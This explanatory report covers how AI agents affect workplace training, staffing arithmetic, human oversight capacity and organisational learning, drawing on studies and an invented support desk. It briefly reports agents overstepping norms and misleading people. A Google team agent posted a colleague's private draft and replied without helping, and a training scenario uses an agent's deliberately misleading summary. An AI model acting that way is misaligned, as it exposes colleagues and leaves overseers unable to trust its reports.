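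Under staged access, beginners start with little or no AI and get more as their skills improve. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024), cited in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), reports that people acquired skills better and were more motivated when they trained with partially automated AI. This supports limiting automation during training, but the study did not test widening access in stages.

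New support workers gained the most from AI suggestions, so a desk that bans AI for the first six months also withholds it from the people it helps most. As a compromise, beginners could start by drafting a reply before they see the AI's suggestion, then move on to reviewing the agent's cases, and finally to taking over cases the agent fails to handle. They would pass a test to move up at each stage, rather than advancing automatically after three months. This sequence fits the evidence, but no one has tested it.

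### Rehearsing failures and explaining answers

In a simulated failure, a trainee takes over a case that the agent has deliberately left in a bad state. The desk might recreate the Taobao refund in which the agent overlooked a service fee. The trainee would get the agent's misleading summary and an irritated message from the customer, and would have to find the missing fee. Afterwards, an experienced worker could point out the record where the trainee could have found it sooner.

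The reason to rehearse is that taking over from an agent seems hard even for people who were present throughout, as Balepur and colleagues' students were. Those students didn't rehearse, so we can't tell from the experiment whether practice would have helped. Airlines have long trained pilots on simulated failures, but a flight simulator reproduces a known aircraft, while a desk has to guess how next month's agent will fail. Real failures from the desk's own records are probably the best material. Rehearsal is a sensible idea for work with AI agents, but no trial has tested it.

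Organisations can also use seeded errors for teaching. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training for the reviewer. They also recommend courses that teach reviewers what kinds of errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to notice when their attention is fading. They warn that monitoring people with seeded errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance. Beginners who fear being judged this way may reject anything doubtful, and so learn little about which doubts are justified.

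Under explanation before acceptance, trainees must say why the agent's answer is right before they can use it. The five programmers who had the assistant write code and also asked questions about it scored well, but the group was small and they chose to ask. Bastani and colleagues' experiment with the guided tutor is better evidence because they assigned the tutor at random. It suggests that making people work on a problem can prevent the harm from ready-made answers, but not that it teaches more than ordinary practice.

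A trainee can also satisfy the requirement by repeating what the agent said, as most of the analysts in the October trial did when they explained their choices. The question should therefore be one that the agent's answer doesn't cover. One example from Mitchell and colleagues is "what evidence would change your mind?" A trainee approving a refund might have to say how much the customer would get if one of the two parcels had arrived. Anyone who understands the refund rules can answer in a few seconds, so the question takes little time when the trainee doesn't need it.

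### Reviewing the agent's drafts together

If AI writes the first draft of a document, a junior lawyer who has never written one has little basis for judging it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a report based on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude, includes a law firm that changed its working practices for this reason. Juniors and seniors there review and revise AI drafts together, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the report.

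Joint review gives juniors feedback and brings back some of the conversations they might otherwise have with an AI model. It seems well suited to teaching them to judge drafts, but less suited to teaching them to write from scratch. It also takes seniors' time, and a junior who waits for the senior to speak first may learn only to agree. Having the junior mark up the draft before the meeting would reduce that risk. The firm's experience is one example of what an organisation can try, but no published results show that its juniors learn more this way.

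Compulsory joint work can also go badly. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., who worked in pairs. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, and every participant had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In the first task, each pair wrote a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet online, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

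The pairs required to follow the procedure averaged 10.7 out of 22, and the others averaged 15.6. About 27% of the pairs with the required procedure handed in nothing, compared with 4% of the others. Some could not manage to meet. But even the pairs who followed the procedure as intended scored only 12.5, so failed meetings don't explain the whole gap.

The true effect may be smaller. All the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, so the time of day may explain some of the gap. The AI model that graded the plans also tended to favour long ones, and allowing for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The result is weak evidence against the law firm's practice, because the experiment matched people by job level and, where possible, by area of work. People matched this way have less to teach each other than a senior lawyer has to teach a junior.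 The result is more useful as a warning about procedures that need two busy people to be free at the same time.

In the second task, employees worked alone on a response to concerns about AI. Those whose pairs had been given the procedure first received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned about Copilot's features. Average scores were 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 35% of the first group and 39% of the second produced a document with full marks. The first group did better on this measure only when people who handed in nothing, 55% of the first group and 37% of the second, are excluded. The shares are then 77% and 62%.

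Farach and colleagues graded documents that people had written with Copilot, so the experiment can't show what they learned to do without Copilot. A firm can't rely on trainees to choose the method that teaches them most. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students preferred the coding agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding their code less well. If unaided practice is optional, the beginners who need it most may skip it, so the firm has to schedule it during working hours and count it as work.

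## How many people are needed, and in which roles

If beginners practise during working hours, the desk has to pay for that time, even though the agent was supposed to reduce the hours worked. Planning for this means distinguishing between headcount (the number of people the desk employs), hours (the time their work takes) and attention (what one person can follow at a given moment). A worker with an angry customer on the phone and six agents waiting for answers may have plenty of hours left in the week, but can't deal with the customer and all six agents at once.

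### From cases to hours to people

The agent resolves 6,000 of the desk's 10,000 weekly cases, so 60% fewer cases reach workers. Workers spend 18 minutes on each of the other 4,000, including two minutes reading the handover. They also check a tenth of the cases the agent closed. At five minutes each, these 600 checks take 50 hours a week.

| Per week | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
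| Cases that workers handle | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Minutes per case | 10 | 18 |
| Hours spent on cases | 1,667 | 1,200 |
| Hours spent checking the agent | 0 | 50 |
| Total hours | 1,667 | 1,250 |
| Average number of people busy | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| Spare people for busy moments | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Staff at work | about 48 | about 37 |

Hours fall by 25%, much less than the number of cases. To turn hours into people, the desk first divides them by the 40 hours in its week, which gives the load, the average number of people busy at any moment. It can't employ only that many, because cases arrive unevenly and a queue would build up whenever several came at once. The square-root staffing rule, from the mathematics of queues, adds a margin:

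staff = load + factor × √load.

The square root comes from how random arrivals vary. A desk that expects 100 cases in an hour will typically get between 90 and 110, while one that expects 400 will typically get between 380 and 420, so the variation is a smaller share of the bigger desk's work. A desk that shrinks therefore needs more spare people relative to its workload, so staff falls by 23%, slightly less than hours do.

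The factor depends on how long a wait is acceptable. Under the usual textbook assumptions, a factor of 1 means that about 22% of customers have to wait, before and after the agent arrives. But each worker takes longer to become free after it arrives, so the average wait for those customers rises from about a minute and a half to more than three minutes.

These figures include only people at work, so if each worker is away for a tenth of the year, the desk needs about 41 on the payroll instead of 37. The practice scheme for beginners, with 60 hours of unaided cases and 13 hours of checks by experienced workers, adds about two more. A desk with busy mornings and quiet afternoons would also need a separate calculation for each part of the day.

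It is hard to predict from an agent's accuracy how much of its work people will need to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. At 10,000 cases a week and five minutes per review, the second system would require 80 more hours of review each week, the work of two full-time employees.

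### When the agent is down

If the agent stops working, all 10,000 cases go back to workers and the load returns to about 42. The desk now has 37 people, so nearly five hours of unfinished work build up every hour. After an eight-hour day, more than 220 cases are waiting. If all 37 people stayed for one extra hour, they could clear almost the whole backlog, so this desk could cope with a one-day outage.

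That assumes workers still handle a simple case in six minutes. If they are out of practice and take nine, the load rises to 49. About 500 cases would be waiting at the end of the day, and everyone would have to work more than two and a half extra hours to clear them.

A better agent leaves the desk more exposed to an outage. Suppose the agent resolves 90% of cases and the rest still take 18 minutes each. With the same rate of checking, the desk needs only about 12 people, and an outage gives them more than three times as much work as they can do. The square-root margin helps little, because it is meant to cover random swings in arrivals, not the loss of a system that resolves most cases. Before cutting staff that far, the desk would need another way to handle an outage, such as a second agent, a contract with an outside call centre or customers who can wait until the next day.

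### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers who study robots faced the question of attention first. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can go without a person's attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. A common version of the formula is

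fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1.

Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's time. During those 30 minutes the person can attend to six other agents, so the fan-out (the number of agents one person can handle) is seven.

In Olsen and Wood's experiments, people directed simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood thought this number depended heavily on the task, so it would be a mistake to give every worker eight agents.

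The formula also overestimates how many agents one person can handle. It assumes that agents need help one at a time, but two may need it at once, and one then has to wait. It also leaves out the time a person needs to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes three minutes, attention time rises from five minutes to eight, and the fan-out falls from seven to fewer than five. An agent that can run alone for an hour may also be doing work too risky to leave unwatched for that long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

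Fan-out, the number of agents per person, is an even less useful measure when somebody has to read what the agent produces. Telling a search robot where to go next takes about as long after a long trip as after a short one, but a report takes longer to read the more the agent has put into it. Suppose an agent writes a report in 30 minutes and a person needs 15 minutes to read it properly. The fan-out is three, and the person gets through four reports an hour. If a new version writes the same report in six minutes, the fan-out drops to 1.4, but the person still gets through four reports an hour. The number of agents per person is therefore nearly meaningless for this kind of work, and an organisation should plan around how many results a person can judge in an hour.

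People can always direct more agents by checking less. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong with that particular code. A manager who sees one engineer directing twenty agents can't tell from the number whether the engineer is very good or has stopped checking their work. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who oversee agents are usually trying to get their own work done at the same time, so they can give oversight only part of their attention.

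### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had come to limit how much the company's AI agents produced. They combined the company's hiring and usage records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

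The ratio depends on the counting method. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the total adds together agents running at the same time, excludes waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. If employees work 50 hours instead, the ratio is just under five to one. The ratio in the research organisation was nineteen to one.

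Reading everything these agents write would be impossible for many employees. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output:

| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

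The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute. At that speed, an engineer who read for ten hours a week would see about 2% of the output. Some of the output probably doesn't need reading, but any code that does takes longer to read than ordinary prose.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions with Claude was spent waiting for a person. An idle agent costs far less than an idle worker, though, and an agent may be waiting because its user has gone to a meeting. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The agents also make it hard for people to decide which request to answer first. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a bleeding finger.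 Some employees have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests.

This meta-work, as the study calls it, includes planning for agents, setting up reviews of their output and building dashboards to monitor them. An automatic classifier, using 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, estimated that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' sessions with Claude. A session can last a minute or a whole afternoon, so the estimate doesn't support news reports that meta-work takes up 22% of employees' time. Calendars are better evidence about hours. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more, though the company's growth may account for part of both increases.

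Engineers also submitted about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. To separate the effect of the agents from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and followed the same people over time. Adopters added much more code, and engineers were no more likely to later delete or undo the agents' code than code that people had written. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and may have done so because they were about to start a suitable project. Wilmers and colleagues also warn that more code isn't necessarily better and may not help the business.

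### Fewer juniors, or a smaller share of them

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of juniors fell from 27% to 9% among Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% across its technical staff. In an April 2026 survey of the company's managers, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Hiring managers also began to put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical knowledge.

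A smaller share of juniors doesn't have to mean fewer juniors. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that Anthropic tripled in size within a year and still hires more technical staff than before. If technical hiring had also tripled, 9% of hires now would be as many juniors as 27% was before. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the company over the period the study describes. If all these figures covered exactly the same period, the number of junior technical employees would have risen by more than 80%. The study therefore shows that Anthropic's growth favoured experienced people, but it doesn't show that the company now employs fewer juniors.

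AI is a likely cause of the fall in juniors' share of technical hires, given what the managers said and how hiring changed in other departments, though the study doesn't show how much of the fall it explains. The company's fast growth might also have led it to prefer experienced people, because they need less supervision. But hiring grew faster outside the technical departments, so growth alone would probably have reduced juniors' share there too, and they remained about a quarter of new hires.

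Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises the objections that researchers raised in the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that Anthropic wrote the report from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. The newspaper expected Anthropic to list on the stock market within weeks, and investors could take fewer junior openings as proof that the product replaces paid work. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer beginners while moving software work to AI. Wilmers and colleagues partly concede this, writing that none of the company's measures to protect its staff directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

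Anthropic is also an unusual employer to generalise from. Its staff helped to build the agents and can often fix them, and its revenue was growing fast enough that it could find other jobs for people whose tasks disappeared. When AI took over writing short texts for the company's website, the team that had written them moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. The support desk may not have such jobs to offer.

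### Specialised supervisors and mixed roles

Anthropic's engineers direct agents and remain engineers. The Taobao workers also had mixed roles, since they supervised the agent's chats while handling their own. An organisation could instead give all the supervision to specialists. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect. Specialists might do better with the agent's chats, but they could become emotionally exhausted and lose their skills over time. Mixed roles gave customers in the workers' own chats more attention, but led workers to take over some of the agent's chats late. The claims about specialists are predictions, because every supervising worker in the experiment had a mixed role.

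Specialisation also increases the number of people needed, an effect the experiment didn't measure. At the support desk, a single team handling the escalated load of 30 needs 30 + √30, or about 35.5 people. Two specialised teams with a load of 15 each need about 37.7 people in total, because a free worker in one team can't help a customer waiting for the other. To make up for this, specialists would have to finish each 18-minute case a little over a minute faster. That seems achievable for disputes that need legal knowledge, but less so for ordinary refunds.

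Mixed roles make better use of quiet time. The single team's margin of 5.5 people gives about 220 paid hours a week spent waiting for cases. The 50 hours of checks would fit into that time, because workers can put off checking a closed case for an hour to help a customer who can't wait that long. But the quiet time comes in short stretches, and a worker who is interrupted three times during one check may miss something a dedicated reviewer would find.

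Workers could rotate between roles, supervising the agent two days a week and handling cases on the other three. This might both limit their time with frustrated customers and preserve some of their practice with cases. Rotation is easier at large desks than at small ones. At a desk with five people, if one were ill, the others would have to choose between supervising the agent and answering customers.

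### What 58 client companies said

Anthropic's customers describe a similar change in hiring in *Working with AI*, the company's report on interviews with 58 American companies, including start-ups, manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers chose the companies for variety and not to represent the economy. Companies that tried Claude and gave up were unlikely to be included, and people may speak differently to a supplier than to an independent researcher.

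About two-thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra hires that growth would once have required. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent started checking documents against its approval rules. Ten companies said AI had led them to hire more, mainly to introduce the tools.

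The absence of layoffs is weak evidence that these companies need as many people as before. Suppose 30% of the support desk's workers leave each year. If the desk stops hiring, its staff will fall from 48 to 37 in about nine months without any dismissals, and eleven people who would have been hired won't be. A company's headcount also doesn't show work lost by outside contractors, and Huxiu reports that nine of the companies had cut outsourcing in areas such as software, customer service and legal work.

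Saving hours doesn't always lead to a smaller staff or more output. Of the uses whose benefits the researchers could identify, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited workers. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI was saving them, because they wanted to spend their ten free hours a week walking the dog. Employees who report a saving may also be given more work, so a company that plans its staffing from their estimates will probably underestimate how much time the agent saves.

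Other savings just move the work to somebody else. People at these companies spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-generated messages that enthusiastic users send to their colleagues. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. If writing such a message with AI saves the sender half an hour, but ten colleagues each spend ten minutes working out what it means, the sender is more productive but the organisation loses 70 minutes overall.

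The interviews suggest that companies gained most when they reorganised jobs around the scarce work. Some gave one person responsibility for a whole process. Others moved people to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code or making sales decisions. This fits the fan-out calculation, in which a faster agent adds nothing once readers are fully occupied. But the companies themselves judged the value of these changes, and they probably talk more readily about reorganisations that succeeded.

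### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service workers. Qi and Wang note that it later moved to bring people back, emphasising empathy and service quality. Klarna kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 full-time workers, although commentators often describe the episode as a failed attempt at automation. The company seems to have decided that it had too few people for the conversations the assistant handled badly. The support desk would be doing the same if it found that 37 people were too few and hired three more, while the agent kept handling its 6,000 cases.

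In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union said that calls were actually increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to the decision, and let the workers keep their jobs.

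Even if the bank was right that it received 2,000 fewer calls a week, that alone didn't justify cutting 45 jobs. If the 45 workers were full-time, they supplied about 1,800 hours a week. Avoiding 2,000 calls would save that much time only if each call took 54 minutes. If each took ten minutes, the saving would be 333 hours, or the work of about eight people. The voice system may also have saved work in other ways.

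Neither case shows how often companies regret replacing people with AI, because a bank that cuts 45 jobs and doesn't need them back attracts less attention than one that apologises. The cases are more useful as a reason to cut jobs slowly. A desk that leaves posts unfilled for a few months can start hiring again before it has lost everyone who knows the work.

### Employment beyond single companies

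If agents let most service desks cut staff as much as the invented one, total employment in call centres should fall, but the cause would be hard to establish. A 5% drop could happen because a little over a fifth of call centres cut staff by 23% and the rest stayed the same. It could also come from bigger cuts at fewer firms, from customers using websites instead of phones, or from a weak economy. Even if the drop began just as AI chatbots spread, the timing alone wouldn't show which explanation was right.

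Evidence on young workers resembles what Anthropic found among its own hires. Researchers at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers. Neely notes that the gap came mostly from weaker hiring, and that the researchers leave open how much of it AI caused. In March 2026, Anthropic also found signs that hiring of young people had slowed in exposed occupations, but no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

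These gaps can appear while the overall labour market looks healthy. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Wilmers's co-authors, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, as Fortune (2026) reports. A young person who can't get a first job in software may work in a shop instead, which keeps the unemployment rate low but doesn't replace the lost training.

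Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, doubts that AI started the decline in job markets exposed to it. He told the Guardian that these markets had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, and some managers may credit AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. His evidence is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole decline since 2022, but it tells us less about the most recent changes, because agents that can do a beginner's whole task arrived well after ChatGPT. A company can work out how AI has affected its own staffing more easily than economists can for a country, if it records which posts it left unfilled and who or what now does that work.

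## Whether the organisation learns from the agent's work

Organisational learning is a lasting improvement in how an organisation does its work. One worker may discover that a certain courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, but the desk has learned this only if colleagues still act on it after that worker leaves.

### Learning and upgrades

Suppose the agent's error rate on the 6,000 cases it closes each week falls from 6% in January to 4% in June, saving the desk $7,200 a week. If the supplier replaced the model in March and nobody changed the instructions or procedures, the desk has learned nothing. Its competitors could buy the same improvement, and a bad update could undo it.

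A desk can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions by keeping a few thousand old cases with known answers and running them through each combination of the two.

| Error rate on the same old cases | January's instructions | June's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Desk that only upgraded, old model | 6% | 6% |
| Desk that only upgraded, new model | 4% | 4% |
| Desk that also learned, old model | 6% | 5% |
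| Desk that also learned, new model | 4% | 3% |

The test misses improvements made outside the agent's instructions, such as the warehouse agreeing to warn the desk about floods. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that comparing models in a fixed organisation answers a different question from comparing organisations that can revise their workflows. A desk that reorganises its work around a new model's strengths has learned something, even though the upgrade prompted the change.

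Stored corrections can improve an agent without changing its model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a short rule for next time. With these rules, one model, Mistral Large, succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without them. When it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, it did so 1.6 times as often. Corrections raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 25% to 40%. Each model also did better when it could read the rules the other had written, so an organisation that changes model supplier may be able to keep what it has learned.

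Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The feedback in their test was always right, and the agents attempted exactly the same tasks again. The results therefore show that an agent can avoid repeating a mistake, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a new case.

### From one mistake to a lasting correction

Suppose an order ships in two parcels, one gets lost, and the agent refunds the whole order. It makes this mistake 60 times a week, at a cost of $3,600. To stop it, somebody has to notice the error, record it and its cause, correct the agent's instructions or the desk's procedure, and check that the error doesn't come back.

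Overpaid refunds are hard to notice because the agent doesn't escalate them, and customers who receive too much seldom complain. The desk checks a tenth of closed cases, so reviewers see about six of these refunds each week. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will find about five. If five different reviewers find one each, each may think it was an isolated mistake.

To know what to change, people need a record like "The agent used the order total because the parcel record has no price", not just "wrong amount". Such details are easier to record while the case is open. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), support workers at Airbnb noted what information an AI assistant had lacked. (The "agent" in the title is the human worker.) Human and AI reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes that workers made during a case, but only 63.9% of those they made afterwards.

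A reviewer who corrects one refund saves $60, but the agent repeats the mistake the next day. Telling the agent to look up the price of each item could save most of the $3,600 every week. Changing the order system to show the price of each parcel would also help workers, who may be making the same mistake. Management researchers call it single-loop learning when an organisation corrects errors within its existing way of working, and double-loop learning when it changes the way of working. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers and found that most firms get no further than single-loop learning. None of the papers measured learning loops as a capability of the whole firm.

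A correction can also cause new errors. An agent told never to refund a whole order that came in several parcels will wrongly deny a full refund to customers who lost every parcel. Testing the new instruction on the stored cases should reveal such errors before they affect customers.

Reviewers can quickly check whether an error has recurred if it used to be common. If the agent were still making this mistake 60 times a week, the chance of reviewers finding none in a week would be under 1%. For a mistake that happens three times a week, the desk would need about three months without finding one to be 95% sure that the rate had fallen. If the supplier changes the model during that time, nobody will know whether the instruction worked.

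### The argument that agents speed up learning

Telling 48 people about a new refund rule takes time, and some of them will forget it. An agent can apply a new instruction to its next case, and its log records what it did on every earlier one. A desk with an agent should therefore learn faster if it records its cases, feeds back accurate corrections, and varies its methods enough to find better ones.

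This is a good argument, but any of the four conditions can fail. The agent's log thoroughly records what the agent did, but it contains much less of what workers know, and they may have reasons not to add it.

### Expertise capture

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how workers' know-how passes into AI systems. The paper calls this expertise capture when a worker contributes judgment, the system retains it, and the organisation still controls it after the worker stops taking part.

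In one example, an assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and a support worker replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The log stores both replies, and a quality team turns the better one into an example that the assistant can look up. The company uses the pair to train the model further, and builds the next assistant on the result. With each step, it becomes harder to tell whose judgment the better reply reflected, or to remove that judgment from the system.

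For the desk, this is organisational learning working as intended. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied similarly spread skilled workers' methods to newer colleagues. But if the desk abolishes the hardship exception next year, it can delete the stored example and still has no reliable way to remove the example's influence from a model it has already trained.

Workers may share less when a firm uses what they reveal to train an AI system. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) presents an economic model in which this training makes the firm less dependent on its workers and so weakens their position when they negotiate next year's pay. Workers who foresee this hold back, which lowers output now and makes the AI system worse. Under some conditions, even the firm ends up worse off than if the technology didn't exist.

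Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports an experiment from the same project, in which 971 people watched one of two videos about AI at work. Only one video explained that AI systems can learn from records of what workers do. Of those who saw that explanation, 41% refused to sell their past survey answers for $10, compared with 25% of the others. Those who refused gave up real money, but survey answers are much less personal than skills built over a career. The experiment also doesn't show how much know-how people withhold from an employer who can see their work.

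In the 2025 version of the experiment, 70% of the workers who saw the explanation wanted the right to sell their own work data. The model shows how selling individually could earn them little. Suppose ten workers know the same way to calm angry customers, and it is worth $10,000 to the firm. Once nine have sold their data, the tenth worker's adds nothing, so nobody can ask for much. If they bargain as a group, they can withhold the method altogether, which lets them claim a share of the $10,000. The model ignores disagreements within the group, which could be serious if some workers know much more than others.

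Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording who contributed each item when it is added, separating workers' general methods from confidential information, and having a procedure for deciding what people can take when they leave. The records would also help a desk trace a bad correction to its source. The paper is conceptual, so it has no data on whether workers would share more under these rules.

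### An agent that didn't know the unwritten rules

Some know-how is missing from the record because nobody thought to write it down. Google gave more than 20 of its teams an agent that stayed in their group chats and documents for up to five months. It could file bugs, schedule meetings and answer questions, and it often acted without being asked. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams in June and July 2026 for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*. The agent was technically capable but kept breaking rules that people on the teams took for granted.

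| Unwritten rule | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Old notes are not current policy | Cited outdated or speculative notes as if they were settled |
| Drafts of a document can differ | Left many comments reporting the differences as errors |
| Executives don't handle routine bugs | Tagged a vice-president in 16 of them |
| Unfinished work is private, even in a shared folder | Posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster |
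| A lively debate is not a conflict | Offered to arrange a meeting to settle it |
| A reply to a request for help means that someone is helping | Replied without helping, so colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it |

Correcting the agent was difficult too. One participant told it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant had "no idea where that updated in her [the agent's] memory". The same person compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. When several people instruct the same agent, none of them can be sure that a correction has lasted or that a colleague won't reverse it.

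Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. This protected their privacy but left the agent with less to learn from. The agent sometimes recovered knowledge the team had lost. When a technical lead asked it about design documents, it found one that had been buried in the chat for a month, and the lead approved it.

Qadri and colleagues chose both enthusiasts and critics to interview, so the interviews can't show how common these problems were. The study also didn't measure whether the teams got more done. The interviewers didn't help build the agent, though they work for the same company.

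### Two companies that fed corrections back

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) follows the whole correction loop in a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services. The team kept a runbook, which is written instructions for dealing with faults. For eight weeks, an agent read each new ticket, consulted the runbook and suggested what to do. For the next nine weeks, it also compared its advice with what the engineers had done, then proposed changes to the runbook for them to accept or reject. The paper's weekly figures add up as follows.

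| | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposed runbook changes | No | Yes |
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook changes by engineers | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Words added to the runbook | 14,270 | 5,966 |
| Average days to resolve a ticket | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The engineers changed the runbook less often after the agent began proposing changes. The proposals probably didn't cause the drop, because the engineers also had twice as many tickets and the runbook may have had fewer gaps left to fill. But there is no sign in the figures that the proposals sped up learning. D'Antonio and Xie report that the engineers liked the system and that tickets were resolved faster over the study, but the average resolution time was longer after the proposals began than before. The study had no comparison team, and the agent used a model that is now old.

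In one week with 21 tickets, the engineers made no changes to the runbook. In the busiest weeks, when the most mistakes occur, engineers have the least time to learn from them. Updating the runbook was part of their job but had a low priority, and D'Antonio and Xie conclude that an agent's suggestions can't replace a policy of requiring or rewarding updates.

Airbnb's results were better. Zhao and colleagues had 40 support workers review an assistant's suggested replies in more than 5,000 cases, noting which of two replies was better, whether they had used it, which documents were relevant and what was missing. The company retrained the assistant on these notes and cut the time between updates from three months to weeks. The assistant's helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and workers adopted its suggestions 4.5% more often. Although it was the model that changed, this counts as organisational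 learning because the improvement came from Airbnb's own corrections.

The score had already risen to 0.691 with notes the company collected in the older, slower way, so collecting them during live work accounts for about 40% of the gain. The study measured the assistant's replies but didn't report whether fewer customers came back with the same problem.

### When the people correcting the agent are wrong

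Airbnb used workers' examples to train the part of its assistant that writes replies, but first an automated filter discarded 34.5% of them. Some workers had contradicted themselves, for instance by rejecting a reply because of its formatting and then using the same formatting. The filter may also have discarded some good examples, but workers' corrections need checking.

A wrong correction also does more damage when it goes to an agent. A worker who misunderstands a refund rule can misapply it only to their own cases, about 108 a week at this desk. The same misunderstanding in the agent's instructions can affect any of its 6,000 cases. Agents can also mislead themselves. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own past feedback because it may take its earlier mistakes as evidence.

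In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) prove in a mathematical model that even a careful supervisor may never find out whether the agent's judgment is better than their own. Their example is a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, whether to perform a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she performs it.

The same thing can happen with refund fraud. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and an agent flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones, which is 45 fraudulent claims and 95 honest ones. A supervisor who investigates only flagged claims will find that about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. The agent still judged 90% of all claims correctly, but she doesn't see the 855 honest claims it let through.

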